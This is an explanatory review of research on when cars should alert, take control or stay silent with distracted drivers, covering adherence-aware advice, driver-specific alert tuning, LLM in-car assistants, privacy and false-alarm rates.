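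Alerts can also build trust. Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, model a system that tells construction workers when to rest. In the model, a worker's trust is the probability that they follow a recommendation. Trust falls if the system stays silent and the worker's health then drops below a threshold. It also falls if the system recommends rest and the worker's health stays above the threshold, as if the advice had been unnecessary. So a recommendation that works can reduce trust. Something similar could happen in a car, where an alert that prevents a crash leaves the driver with no sign that it was necessary.

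Mollabagher and colleagues compared a system that plans two steps ahead with one that learned by trial and error to plan for the long run. For workers whose trust changes quickly, the two-step planner tended to stay silent, because a rest takes up working time and brings little immediate benefit. The long-run planner made recommendations to build trust. The study used simulated workers, so the result depends on the assumed rules for trust.

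### The best advice for someone who sometimes ignores it

Planning for a person who follows only some advice is called adherence-aware decision-making. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model such a person with a number θ (theta), the probability that they follow a recommendation. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done out of habit:

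actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

The simplest example has two steps, which could stand for two lane changes. Out of habit, the driver stays in a lane that works well. Another lane is slightly better, but the driver must soon leave it, and by habit would do this wrongly and get stuck. With one set of values, habit alone scores 0.5 and following the system's advice on both moves scores 0.55. A driver who follows each piece of advice half the time scores only 0.275, because they often make the first move and then get the second wrong. The advice helps only drivers who follow it more than 95% of the time, so it would be better to say nothing to everyone else.

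Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any θ between 0 and 1, advice designed for a perfectly obedient person can be arbitrarily worse than no advice. Advice designed with the right θ is never worse than no advice, because the software can always recommend what the person would do anyway, which in a car is the same as staying silent.

The loss from ignoring partial adherence depends on the person's habits. In a simulation of a machine that wears out, the loss reached 13.34% of the best achievable result when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. Even with that habit, there was no loss if the operator followed at least 88% of the advice. When the operator had better habits, the largest loss was 4.01%.

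If no decision affects later ones, however, the best advice is the same for every θ. An alert telling a distracted driver to look up is close to this case, because the driver should look up however often they respond to alerts. Responsiveness then affects only whether the alert is worth giving. Partial adherence matters more for advice about a sequence of moves.

The exception also assumes that people who ignore advice do the same thing whatever the advice was. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its simulated driver is following another car at 23 metres a second, and the best action is to speed up gently. The driver follows any advice 45% of the time. When advised to speed up gently, the driver brakes 44% of the time. When advised to hold speed, the driver usually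 holds speed or speeds up. Advising the driver to hold speed therefore has a lower expected cost (0.916) than advising the best action (1.023). If the driver follows 80% of advice, advising the best action is slightly better. Ma and colleagues invented the driver's responses, but the earlier simulator study in which warnings made some impulsive drivers speed up suggests that people can react in unhelpful ways.

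### A lane-change adviser that expects to be ignored

Sun, Bang and Malikopoulos (2025), in *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to driving. Their software uses the position, speed and lane of the car and five surrounding vehicles to advise the driver to move left, move right or stay in lane. It learns by trial and error, gaining points for keeping close to the desired speed and losing them for pointless lane changes, getting too close to other vehicles and missing chances to move to a faster lane.

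θ is unknown at the start, so the software estimates it from the share of past advice that the driver followed. When it calculates the long-run value of a move, it gives weight θ to the driver following the next advice and 1 − θ to the driver following habit. In one of the paper's examples, advising the driver to stay in lane is risky because a driver who ignores the advice may move left into a queue. The software instead advises moving right, which keeps the car away from the queue.

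Sun and colleagues tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a 300-metre stretch of four-lane city freeway. CARLA's autopilot took the place of a human driver and followed the advice half the time, at random. Otherwise it stayed in its lane unless traffic slowed. The table compares this default behaviour with two kinds of software trained by trial and error, one of which treats the driver's disobedience as random noise.

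| Measure | Habit alone | Ordinary software | Adherence-aware software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (seconds) | 38.83 | 35.05 | 34.65 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 23.47 | 29.56 | 31.02 |
| Penalty for pointless lane changes | 29.50 | 22.69 | 3.29 |
| Penalty for getting too close | 150.78 | 198.62 | 179.17 |

The adherence-aware software cut travel time by 10.76% compared with habit alone, but the ordinary software achieved most of that. Allowing for partial adherence saved a further 0.4 seconds, or about 1%, though it made a much bigger difference to pointless lane changes. The paper also reports a 31.33% increase in total points over the ordinary software, calculated by dividing the gap by the higher score. Dividing by the lower score gives 46%. Neither percentage means much, because the researchers had shifted the scores by a constant.

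Both kinds of software got closer to other vehicles than the driver did by habit. The penalty was 19% higher with the adherence-aware software. Sun and colleagues explain that speed dominated the points, so the software accepted more risk for a faster trip. This would be like setting L too low in the expected-cost rule. DeCastro and colleagues also had to choose such weights when they trained software in HMIway-env, and they set the penalty for a crash at 5 points and the reward for speed at up to 5.

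The simulated driver had the same 50% chance of following any advice at any time. Real drivers are probably more likely to follow advice that suits them. Sun and colleagues leave changes in compliance to future work. Estimating θ by counting is also difficult. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) points out that advice provides evidence of compliance only if it differs from what the traveller would have done anyway. A driver who was about to stay in lane appears to follow advice to do so, just as a driver who was about to look up appears to respond to an alert.

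### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that p and r are known, but a car has to estimate them. Suppose the driver is known to be distracted 80% of the time, but is equally likely to be Homer or Bart. The average r is 0.455, so at an h of 0.01 the car should take control, which has an expected loss of 5, compared with 5.36 for an alert. If the car could identify the driver, it would alert Homer and take control from Bart, which would reduce the average loss by 1.6 per decision, to 3.4. An alert helps identify the driver. If a distracted driver looks up, there is a 99% chance that it is Homer, and if he doesn't, there is a 91% chance that it is Bart. It can therefore make sense to give an alert even though its expected loss is 0.36 higher, because the response can improve later decisions.

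The estimate of p can be wrong too. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitoring system that can set aside its quick estimate when the risk of error is too high. The car must still choose what to do then, and the rule can't be applied without a value for p.

Drivers may also adapt to the system. If a brief glance at the road restarts the timer on the European gaze warning, a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 3 seconds and then the road for half a second could spend 86% of the time looking at the phone without triggering the warning. A driver who wants the car to do more of the driving could ignore alerts until it takes control. Feng notes that people can rate an automated car favourably and still try to get round the restriction that stops it speeding. The rule treats p and r as facts about the driver, but a driver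 who understands the system can deliberately change the behaviour it observes.

The rule also leaves open whose losses count. Distracted drivers were about 40% of the dead in NHTSA's figures, so if L included only their share, it would fall from 1000 to about 400. The expected loss from silence would then be 3.2 for Bart at an h of 0.01, and the car would stay silent instead of taking control. Some of k also falls on the traffic behind. The annoyance in w falls mostly on the driver, so drivers who could set w themselves could avoid alerts while increasing the risk to people outside the car.

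## The view that intervention should be fitted to each driver

The Toyota researchers who built HMIway-env think cars should learn to tell drivers apart, so that they could alert one and take control from another. DeCastro and colleagues object that today's lane-keeping and collision systems give the same help to "a teenage novice requiring momentary, repeated help" and to an experienced driver who is impaired and needs much more. They would rather have a car work like a good driving instructor, who watches how a pupil drives before deciding how to help. They argue that help at the wrong time or in the wrong form can make people perform worse and trust the system less, which makes it harder to help them later.

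Gopinath and colleagues describe a driver on the phone who fails to notice a car merging from the next lane. That driver needs an alert immediately, but a car that gave alerts indiscriminately would exhaust the driver's patience. Sumner and colleagues similarly criticize "one-size-fits-all" systems, which fit the average person and can misjudge people far from the average.

The expected-cost rule shows how much fitting the response to each driver could help. With the same illustrative figures as before and an h of 0.01, the best single response for all four example drivers is an alert, with an average expected loss of 3.7. But Lisa doesn't need an alert, and Bart needs the car to take control. Choosing the best response for each driver would reduce the average loss to 2.5, a third less. The gain from fitting shrinks as danger grows. At an h of 0.05, the average loss is 5 if the car takes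 control from everyone and 4.25 if it fits its response to each driver.

These savings depend on real drivers differing as much as the four examples do, and on the car correctly identifying its driver's type.

### Inferring a driver's type from driving

Most ordinary trips reveal little about the driver, so DeCastro and colleagues designed software that combines many short stretches of driving by the same person. It feeds each 20-second stretch, or 100 simulator steps, into a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. It then averages the memories from eight stretches and reduces the result to two numbers, which place the driver on a map where drivers who behave alike should be close together.

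During training, another network has to imitate the driver's behaviour using the two numbers and the traffic around the car, and the software learns to tell the imitation from the original. This encourages the two numbers to carry information about how the person drives. The researchers also used contrastive training, which compares pairs of points on the map. If both points have the same label, such as "Bart", the penalty is d², where d is the distance between them. If the labels differ, the penalty is:

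max(0, ε − d)²

Here ε (epsilon) is the minimum distance the researchers want between drivers of different types. If ε is 2, for example, two points 0.5 apart get a penalty of 0.25 when their labels match and 2.25 when they don't. Training therefore pulls drivers of the same type together and pushes different types apart until they reach that distance.

DeCastro and colleagues generated about 17 hours of simulated driving for each of the four drivers and assumed that a fifth of the data had labels. They measured the separation between types with a statistic that is higher when two groups overlap less. The statistic averaged 435 without labels, 2,872 with labels only for how much help a driver wanted, and 4,940 with labels for the driver's identity.

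Even with the drivers' names as labels, the network had trouble telling Lisa from Marge. That would matter in a car, because at an h of 0.01 the rule favours silence for Lisa and an alert for Marge. DeCastro and colleagues suspect that the merging scenario caused the difficulty. Another possible cause is that drivers who are seldom distracted give the software few chances to observe how they respond to an alert, in which case a car would take longest to learn about its most attentive drivers.

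A real driver's type isn't known in advance. DeCastro and colleagues suggest asking some drivers about their preferences, which would be easier than establishing their type. But a preference for alerts is not the same as responsiveness, since a driver who hates chimes may still look up at every one.

### What fitted alerts achieved in the simulator

DeCastro and colleagues first taught a simulated driver to drive, then trained the alert software by trial and error with that driver at the wheel. The software lost 10 points for each step the driver spent distracted. It gained 10 points for staying silent after a step in which the driver was attentive, and 30 points whenever it gave an alert and a distracted driver became attentive.

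The table compares software trained for each driver with software trained for an average driver (α = β = 0.5, η = 0.505) by the average distraction penalty per trip. A score closer to zero means less distraction.

| Driver | Fitted alerts | Average setting | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | −85 | −181 | −192 |
| Marge | −80 | −45 | −176 |
| Bart | −123 | −744 | −745 |
| Homer | −117 | −162 | −770 |
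| Average | −101 | −283 | −471 |

Fitted alerts also gave the highest average score for speed, at 448, compared with 423 for the average setting and 427 without alerts. However, Bart accounts for 85% of the advantage of fitted alerts over the average setting. For Homer, the average setting achieved 93% of the improvement that fitted alerts did. Marge was less distracted with the average setting than with her own, although she drove more slowly.

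Bart's result conflicts with the model. The speed reward is at most 5 points a step, so his speed score of 444 means his trips averaged at least 89 steps. At 10 points for each distracted step, his penalty of 123 means about 12 distracted steps, or at most 14% of the trip. Under the printed equations, an alert that is always in effect can reduce his distraction only from 80% to 79%. Lisa's scores also conflict with the model. They imply that she was distracted for at most 10% of the trip, but the equations allow no less than 19%.

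The results without alerts and with the average setting are consistent with the equations. Bart's penalty of 745 without alerts is what a driver distracted 80% of the time would incur over 93 steps, and his 744 with the average setting matches a 79% share over 94 steps. Only the fitted results for Bart and Lisa are better than the equations allow, and the paper does not explain why. If these two drivers had done as well as the equations allow over 89 steps, their penalties would have been 703 and 169. The average for fitted alerts would then be −267, close to the −283 for the average setting.

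This is what the model should lead us to expect. Better timing cannot do much for a driver whom alerts hardly affect.

Another problem is that the software earns points for a successful alert even when the driver would have recovered without it. The table shows the average credit for alerting each driver while they are distracted, and how much of that credit is for recoveries the alert caused.

| Driver | Credit per alert | Credit for unaided recovery | Credit due to the alert |
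|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 24.3 | 24 | 0.3 |
| Marge | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Bart | 6.3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Homer | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The software gets almost as much reward for alerting Lisa as for alerting Homer, though the alert barely helps her. It gets none for staying silent while she is distracted, so the reward encourages needless alerts. A reward based only on the credit in the last column would depend on each driver's responsiveness to alerts. That credit is easy to calculate in a simulator, where the researchers know each driver's chance of recovering unaided, but a car would have to estimate that chance from occasions when it stayed silent.

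DeCastro and colleagues also gave each driver the software trained for their own type. They did not report what happens if the car mistakes Homer for Bart, which is the main risk of fitting. A system that infers the type from driving will sometimes make this mistake, while the average setting avoids it because it is the same for every driver.

### Less distraction but closer calls

Reducing distraction doesn't guarantee safer driving, even in the simulator. Gopinath and colleagues trained the driver and the alert software together for two example drivers who were equally prone to distraction. One was cautious and responsive, with a γ (the same quantity as η) of 1.0, and the other was less cautious and less responsive, with a γ of 0.1. In one set of trials, the responsive driver had a lower distraction penalty (39 versus 316) but came closer to hitting the car ahead, with a smallest time to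 collision of 0.19 seconds versus 0.48 seconds.

The pattern held when the researchers changed how many points the software received for staying silent. At the highest setting, the smallest times to collision were 0.26 and 0.52 seconds. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the responsive driver and the software could follow the car ahead more closely because there was more confidence that an alert would work.

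If that is right, the driver gave up some of the safety benefit by keeping a smaller gap. The scoring may also have encouraged this. In the version that DeCastro and colleagues used, the software lost 5 points for a crash and earned 30 for a single successful alert, though a crash may also have lost it the points it would have earned during the rest of the trip. They reported speed and distraction for their four drivers, but not crashes or time to collision, so we can't tell whether fitted alerts made those trips safer.

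### Fitted warnings for real drivers

The study by Sumner and colleagues, in which warnings slowed some drivers at yellow lights and sped up others, comes closest to testing this approach on people. In their statistical model, the effect of a warning was:

change in speed = −11.14 + 0.9 × fun-seeking score

The change in speed after a warning is zero at a score of about 12.4. Someone who scored 10 would slow down by about 2.1 and someone who scored 14 would speed up by about 1.5, presumably in metres per second, the unit used elsewhere in the paper. The average score was 11.7 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so if scores followed a bell curve, a little over a third of participants would speed up after a warning.

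Other questionnaires gave similar results. Warnings had a worse effect on people who said they acted rashly when in a good mood, and on those who admitted to more driving violations. But a laboratory test of how long people take to cancel an action they have already started gave the opposite result. People who took longer, which usually indicates poor self-control, slowed down more when they saw warnings. Whether impulsive drivers respond badly to warnings therefore depends on how researchers measure impulsivity. With this many measures and only 27 people, some of the relationships could also be due to chance.

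Sumner and colleagues then tried to identify these differences from driving alone. As in the earlier simulation, a recurrent network reduced recent driving to two numbers. Contrastive training organized these numbers by fun-seeking, acting rashly in a good mood, self-reported violations and reaction time in a laboratory task. A separate rule used the two numbers to predict how much a warning would slow that person, and the software showed or withheld the warning based on the prediction. The researchers trained the system on 26 of the 27 participants, tested it on the other, and repeated this for each participant.

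The researchers assessed the finished system using laps each person had already driven, without having anyone drive with it. They averaged the laps in which the software would have made the same choice about whether to give a warning.

| How the warning is chosen | Average speed at yellow lights (m/s) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never show it | 17.36 | 50% |
| Always show it | 15.48 | 50% |
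| Choose at random | 15.69 | 50% |
| Fitted, from a single moment | 15.50 | 51% |
| Fitted, averaged over a period | 15.10 | 56% |

Balanced accuracy measures how often the software made the better choice for a driver, and 50% is no better than guessing. Always showing the warning reduced speed by 1.88 metres a second, and the better fitted version reduced it by a further 0.38, or about 1.4 km/h. The standard error of each average speed was about 1.1 metres a second. Drivers were 0.59 metres a second slower with the fitted version than with random choice, but the standard error of that difference was 1.58, so the study can't show that fitting helps.

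The evidence that drivers respond differently to the same warning is stronger than the evidence that a car can predict which drivers will respond well. If warnings really made a third of drivers speed up, a system that could reliably identify those drivers should have produced a larger gain.

Slower driving at a yellow light is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a driver who is too close to stop may be safer maintaining speed. And a study of traffic-light warnings cannot show whether a car could learn which distracted drivers will look up at an alert.

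### Fitting alerts to what drivers want

Researchers at Honda fit warnings to a driver's preferences. In *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024), Puphal, Flade and colleagues assume that defensive drivers want early warnings and confident drivers want late ones. Their software predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next 8 seconds and calculates the risk of a collision. For a defensive driver, it uses a higher uncertainty about those positions and multiplies the risk by 10, so the warning comes sooner. For a confident driver, it uses a lower uncertainty and multiplies the risk by 0.1.

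The software also accounts for the driver's mistakes, such as failing to notice a vehicle or misjudging its speed. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations of situations such as a motorcyclist changing lanes or a pedestrian stepping out, and compared the results with a system that used no information about the driver. Defensive drivers who had made an error received a warning 1.55 seconds earlier on average. For confident drivers, the software removed false alarms in 28% of the simulated cases.

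Confident drivers who had made an error received their warnings 0.24 seconds later on average and 7.75 seconds later in the worst case. Fitting warnings to a driver's preference can therefore take help away from someone who needs it. A confident driver who hasn't seen a motorcycle needs a warning as much as a defensive driver who hasn't seen it.

Puphal and colleagues chose the settings to give defensive drivers earlier warnings and confident drivers fewer false alarms, so the results partly reflect that choice. They also assumed that the car had perfect information about the driver's type and errors. They estimate that the benefit disappears if the setting is wrong by about 0.5, which is the difference between their normal and defensive drivers. They have not yet tested the system with people.

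Fitting alerts to how a driver responds to them avoids part of this problem, because it depends on the alerts' effect on the driver, not on how many the driver would like. But preferences still matter if a driver who dislikes the alerts starts to ignore them or turns them off.

### Assistants that choose their words and timing

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, allow a car to vary the wording of a message as well as its timing. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the example of a tired driver making a phone call while changing lanes in heavy traffic. A conventional system might tell this driver only to focus on driving. Inoshita's software combines estimates of the traffic, the car's movement, and the driver's emotion and behaviour into a risk score. It also records risky behaviour during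 the trip. A language model uses all of this to write a short message.

The messages scored 9.1% higher than fixed rules on relevance to the situation, but the scores came from formulas and other language models, not from drivers. A message that fits the situation well may take longer to understand than a chime, which could matter if the driver has only two seconds to brake.

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Assistant*, analysed data from 36 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car, where drivers may do things other than drive. An eye tracker followed what the driver was doing, and a language model combined this with information about traffic, pedestrians, the road, light and weather to determine when to intervene. The system then offered friendly advice without giving orders. The comparison system gave fixed spoken messages about the road ahead, whatever the driver was doing.

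The table shows how many side tasks, such as reading on a phone or reaching for something on the back seat, drivers did on average in each five-minute section.

| Road section | Fixed messages | Persuasive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low risk (rain, slippery road) | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium risk (roadworks, single lane) | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High risk (evening, heavy traffic) | 1.66 | 3.11 |

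Drivers did about 19% fewer side tasks with the assistant than with fixed messages over the whole drive, but 87% more in the most dangerous section. With fixed messages, they cut back sharply on their own when the traffic became heavy. They cut back much less with the assistant, perhaps because its gentle tone made the situation seem less serious or because they relied on it to tell them when to stop. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the assistant worked better at low and medium risk. They also report that the length of drivers' fixations varied less from section to section, which they take as a sign of more stable attention. For safety, though, a steady number of side tasks is worse than one that falls when the danger rises.

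The two systems also differed in wording, timing and display, which included a cartoon face, so the study can't show which difference mattered. If everyone drove with the fixed messages first, as the description suggests, practice or boredom could explain some of the change. The study didn't report how well people took over the driving.

### Conversation for tired drivers

A conversation might also keep a driver alert during a long, dull trip. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, tested this with 40 people in a real self-driving car on a closed track, at up to 50 km/h and with a safety driver beside them. After several monotonous laps, a voice assistant called Zoe talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking questions such as what they could see around them. The other 15 had no conversation during the drive.

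People who talked to Zoe rated themselves less sleepy afterwards, while the others stayed sleepier than they had been at the start. The final ratings came within minutes of the conversation, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. The study did not report whether people who had talked to Zoe took over the driving any better. Cockram and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which people with a voice agent were 39% more likely to take over successfully. Fatigue is different from distraction, and a conversation that wakes up a bored driver could take attention from a busy one.

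The interviews give some support for fitting interventions to each driver. Some participants wanted brief safety prompts, some wanted entertainment, and some valued company. Almost everyone agreed that Zoe would help drivers stay alert, but some said they wouldn't want it in their own car. Participants who hadn't grown sleepy during the drive complained about distraction more often, though some of them had only heard a demonstration afterwards. A car could offer conversation only to drivers who seem tired, which would require it to assess their current state but not their personality.

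Letting the driver start the conversation is another way to avoid bad timing. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) describes an assistant that stayed silent until the driver called it by name. It also reports results that contradicted the researchers' expectation that steady conversation would distract drivers. But a driver who hasn't noticed a hazard won't ask about it.

### When to speak and when to stay silent

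Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, compared an assistant that announced every event with one that sometimes waited or stayed silent. Their 41 participants rode as passengers in a fully automated car simulated in virtual reality, and used a phone for part of the time. The selective assistant announced an emergency vehicle immediately, for example, but waited for a break in the phone task to report a later arrival time. It said nothing about a pedestrian if the passenger was watching the road and could already see them.

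On seven-point scales, passengers rated the selective assistant as less interruptive than the one that announced everything, with averages of 2.14 and 3.71. But they also rated it as less useful, at 3.71 compared with 4.51. The lower usefulness ratings came from cases where the assistant stayed silent. Delayed messages did not differ significantly in usefulness from immediate ones. Some passengers disliked silence because they couldn't tell whether the car had noticed the event.

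People who already trusted automated cars rated the selective approach as more appropriate (the correlation was 0.79). This suggests a car could stay silent more often with some people than with others. But the researchers decided in advance when the assistant would speak, and it did not learn from each passenger. The participants also had no responsibility for driving, so the study shows what people find intrusive but doesn't show what brings a distracted driver's attention back.

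A system can improve the timing of its alerts somewhat by watching the road more carefully, even if it knows nothing about the driver. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) trained software on dashcam video to decide each second whether to stay silent, issue an alert, or wait for more evidence. When it waits, it changes which images it examines next. On 221 recordings of drivers taking over from an assistance system, it detected 88.7% of the events in the test's five-second window, compared with 74.2% for an earlier system. But on a larger set of dashcam recordings, it was right about only 19% of the seconds it flagged as dangerous. A car would need to know whether the driver had already seen the danger to avoid many of the remaining needless alerts.

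### Why a driver's profile can become wrong

A system that learns about a driver also changes what the driver does. In Feng's roadworks example, a car prompts the driver to look at the road. If the car treats every prompted glance as evidence of attentiveness, it will overrate the driver. Feng also warns that prompts can seem to work because cars gave them in easier situations or to more responsive people. To measure a prompt's effect, researchers need to choose at random between different prompts and no prompt in comparable situations.

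Drivers' habits also change, which can make an old profile misleading. Suppose a driver learned to ignore a car's collision alerts because most were false. If a software update removes the false alarms, the driver may become more responsive, but a car that relies on the old profile would still treat them as someone who ignores alerts. Feng proposes comparing software that uses a driver's behaviour over many trips with software that uses only recent behaviour and software that uses no past behaviour.

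A stored profile can also be wrong for the current drive. A normally attentive driver may be upset or in a hurry, or someone else may be using the car. Fitting intervention to the driver's current state would handle these cases better, but it gives the system less data to learn from. In Sumner and colleagues' study, the version that used a single moment was no better than always showing the warning.

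### Privacy

A car that infers impulsivity has information that its driver may never have told anyone. Sumner and colleagues list private information as a drawback of questionnaires and driving records. But their network learns to estimate some of the same questionnaire scores from the way people drive, so drivers could reveal their scores without answering any questions. An insurer or employer might want that information, and a driver might object to a car holding it even if nobody else saw it.

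Supporters of fitting intervention to each driver can reply that cars already keep profiles. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes cars that recognise a driver by key fob, phone or face and restore their preferred seat position, mirrors, climate and music. Storing a profile is therefore practical, but an estimate of how rashly someone acts reveals more about them than their seat position does, and it could affect what they pay for insurance.

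A better reply is to process the data inside the car. Inoshita found that small language models, which could run on a car's own computer, wrote better messages than larger ones reached over the internet. However, the estimate of the driver's emotion mattered most to message quality, so this approach depends on some of the most personal information a car can collect. Cockram and colleagues stored transcripts on the phone that ran Zoe, but Zoe used a live connection to an OpenAI model, so what people said still had to leave the car. Keeping all the data on board would also make it harder to improve the system with data from many drivers, as Sumner and colleagues hope to do.

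The car could also collect less data. The expected-cost rule uses estimates of how likely a driver is to be distracted and how much an alert helps, but not the reasons for either. A car could record how often a driver looked up with and without an alert and never estimate their personality. Even this record would be sensitive, because it would show how often the driver had looked away, which an insurer or a court might want to know after a crash.

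## The view that one rule should serve all drivers

A car that fits its alerts to the driver has to work out what kind of driver it has, and there is little evidence that cars can do this. Supporters of a single rule would rather design alerts that make sense to any driver. Ljung Aust, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars make a detailed case for this in *Key Human Factors Development Principles for DMS Enhanced Collision Avoidance System Development*, which deals with collision alerts in cars that also monitor the driver.

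### Learning what an alert means

Ljung Aust and colleagues begin their argument with how rarely a driver needs a collision alert. In 2020 the United States had 1.33 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, and the average car covered about 13,500 miles, which works out to roughly one death per 5,500 years of driving. Lesser crashes are far more common, but in their view a driver may need an alert to escape a severe crash only once in a decade, or once in a lifetime.

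Drivers can't learn what a sound means from a single event. Many don't learn it beforehand either, as the Volvo researchers cite studies in which at least half of customers learned how these systems work by trial and error. Drivers therefore have to learn from minor events, in which the gap ahead is shrinking and they can see that things would have gone badly if it had kept shrinking.

So alerts have to come often enough to learn from, and each one has to seem justified. Ljung Aust and colleagues use the term marginal trust for the trust a person gains or loses with each new experience. A driver who looks up from the radio at an alert will trust the next one a little more if the car ahead is slowing, and a little less if the road is empty.

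The Volvo researchers expect computers in cars to improve, but they still consider tuning alerts to each driver "a too large and complex undertaking to warrant the effort required". A manufacturer sells hundreds of thousands of cars or more, and its designers can't be in each one to explain what a chime meant. The researchers prefer principles that hold for people in general. They do not estimate the cost or benefit of tuning, so this is a judgement about effort, which could change.

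An earlier US government programme made the same choice for a similar reason. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, acknowledge that tailoring the system to individual drivers may be important, but they planned the first version around one "nominal" driver because the programme lacked the resources to do more.

### One alert, two drivers

A collision alert that comes very early seems false. Ljung Aust and colleagues give the example of a car that warns 5 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. At 50 km/h the vehicle is still about 69 metres away, and most drivers would see no danger. An alert half a second before impact leaves no time to react. Manufacturers choose a time in between, such as 1.7 seconds, assuming that no driver would deliberately let the gap get that small.

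A single rule is a problem because drivers judge an alert when they see the road, and they don't all see it at the same moment. A driver looking at a screen needs 0.5 to 0.7 seconds to look up.

| Driver | Time to collision when the alert sounds | Time to look up | Time to collision when the driver judges the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 1.7 s | 0.5–0.7 s | 1.0–1.2 s |
| Attentive, same alert | 1.7 s | none | 1.7 s |
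| Attentive, delayed alert | 1.0–1.2 s | none | 1.0–1.2 s |

A distracted driver who looks up at an alert sees a small gap and thinks the alert was right, while an attentive driver hears it with more room to spare and is more likely to think it was false. Ljung Aust and colleagues therefore propose delaying the alert by 0.5 to 0.7 seconds for a driver who is already looking ahead, which leaves that driver as much time to respond as the distracted one has. They decided against silencing it because a driver can look straight at a hazard and fail to notice it.

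Delaying the alert leaves the driver less time to react, though, and the camera can't easily tell a driver who has seen the hazard from one who is looking at it without noticing it. At 50 km/h, a car 1.1 seconds from a stationary vehicle has about 15 metres left. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 12 of those metres, which leaves the driver about 0.2 seconds to reach the pedal. An alert at that point can soften the crash but will rarely prevent it unless the car also brakes by itself. If the vehicle ahead is moving and the car is closing on it at only 18 km/h, the same 1.1-second gap leaves about 0.8 seconds, which is a more realistic time to react in.

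The delay adapts only to where the driver is looking at that moment. Homer and Lisa, the most and least alert-dependent of the Toyota researchers' simulated drivers, would get the same alert whenever their eyes were in the same place. In the expected-cost rule, the car updates p, the chance that the driver is distracted, but uses the same r, the chance that an alert works, for everybody. This approach needs no history of the driver, so it works on the first drive in a hired car and creates no profile that an insurer could request. However, it can't allow for a driver who looks up late or not at all.

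### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alerts

Developers try to avoid needless alerts by listing exceptions, such as overtaking, when the time to collision can get very short while the driver is fully in control. No list covers every case, and Ljung Aust and colleagues report that developers tend to hold alerts back when they are unsure whether the driver needs one.

Better sensors don't remove the problem, because hazards are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that this alone can make most collision alerts false, even with a sensitive detector that makes few errors. Suppose that one moment in 1,000 contains a real hazard, and that the detector catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe moments. In 100,000 moments there are 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99.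 There are also 99,900 safe moments, and 1% of those gives 999 false alarms. The share of alerts that are true is:

true alerts ÷ all alerts = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 9%

Ljung Aust and colleagues argue that an alert has to be right more than half the time, or it will seem random to the driver. Meeting that standard here would mean cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. But an alert can be right less than half the time and still be far from random. One that sounded at random would be right once in 1,000 times, so one that is right 9% of the time does 90 times better than chance. Drivers may not see it that way, and the Volvo researchers accept that nobody has yet established what ratio of true to false alerts drivers need.

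Driver monitoring raises the share of alerts that the driver needs. If the driver looks away a fifth of the time, and hazards are no more or less likely then, the driver needs only about 20 of the 1,098 alerts in the example, or 2%. If the car stayed silent whenever the driver was looking ahead, it would give about 220 alerts, and the driver would still need 20 of them, or 9%. Delaying alerts removes fewer of them, because attentive drivers avoid only those they prevent by braking or steering during the delay.

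On real roads, collision alerts are far more common than the crashes they are meant to prevent. Smith and Zhang describe a US trial in which the first 15 drivers heard about four alerts per 100 miles and tended to call the system unreliable. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) gives a rate of about one per 100 miles for the finished trial. Even at that lower rate, a car driven 13,500 miles a year would give about 1,550 alerts over a working life of 11.5 years. An older estimate cited by Smith and Zhang puts its chance of striking another vehicle from behind in a police-recorded crash at 9% over the same period. That makes about 17,000 alerts for each such crash. Some of the alerts will have followed real close calls, but the driver has no easy way to tell which.

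Drivers also seem to become less tolerant of alerts over time. In a pilot study before the trial, four drivers kept a car for a week and heard almost ten alerts per 100 miles, but rated false alerts as fairly infrequent. Drivers in the main trial complained more, even though they heard fewer alerts. Smith and Zhang suspect that the novelty had faded. If so, researchers can learn little about alarm fatigue from a test that lasts an afternoon.

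### Acting on alerts and relaxing without them

The researcher J. Meyer distinguished compliance, acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, taking no action as long as it doesn't. On this account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed hazards mainly reduce reliance. Later experiments have given mixed support to such a clean division.

A driver using the detector in the example above could easily learn to ignore its chime (low compliance) and to feel safe when it is silent (high reliance). Its alerts are true 9% of the time, and its silence is correct about 99.999% of the time. The second figure is so high mostly because hazards are rare. Even a car with no detector would be correctly silent 99.9% of the time.

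Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four laboratory experiments in which 256 people checked the quality of a product with the help of an alarm while doing other work. When at most half of the alarms were true and people could not check them, most people ignored a significant number of them. Some followed about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. When people could check an alarm against other information, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. An extra task changed how they used the check.

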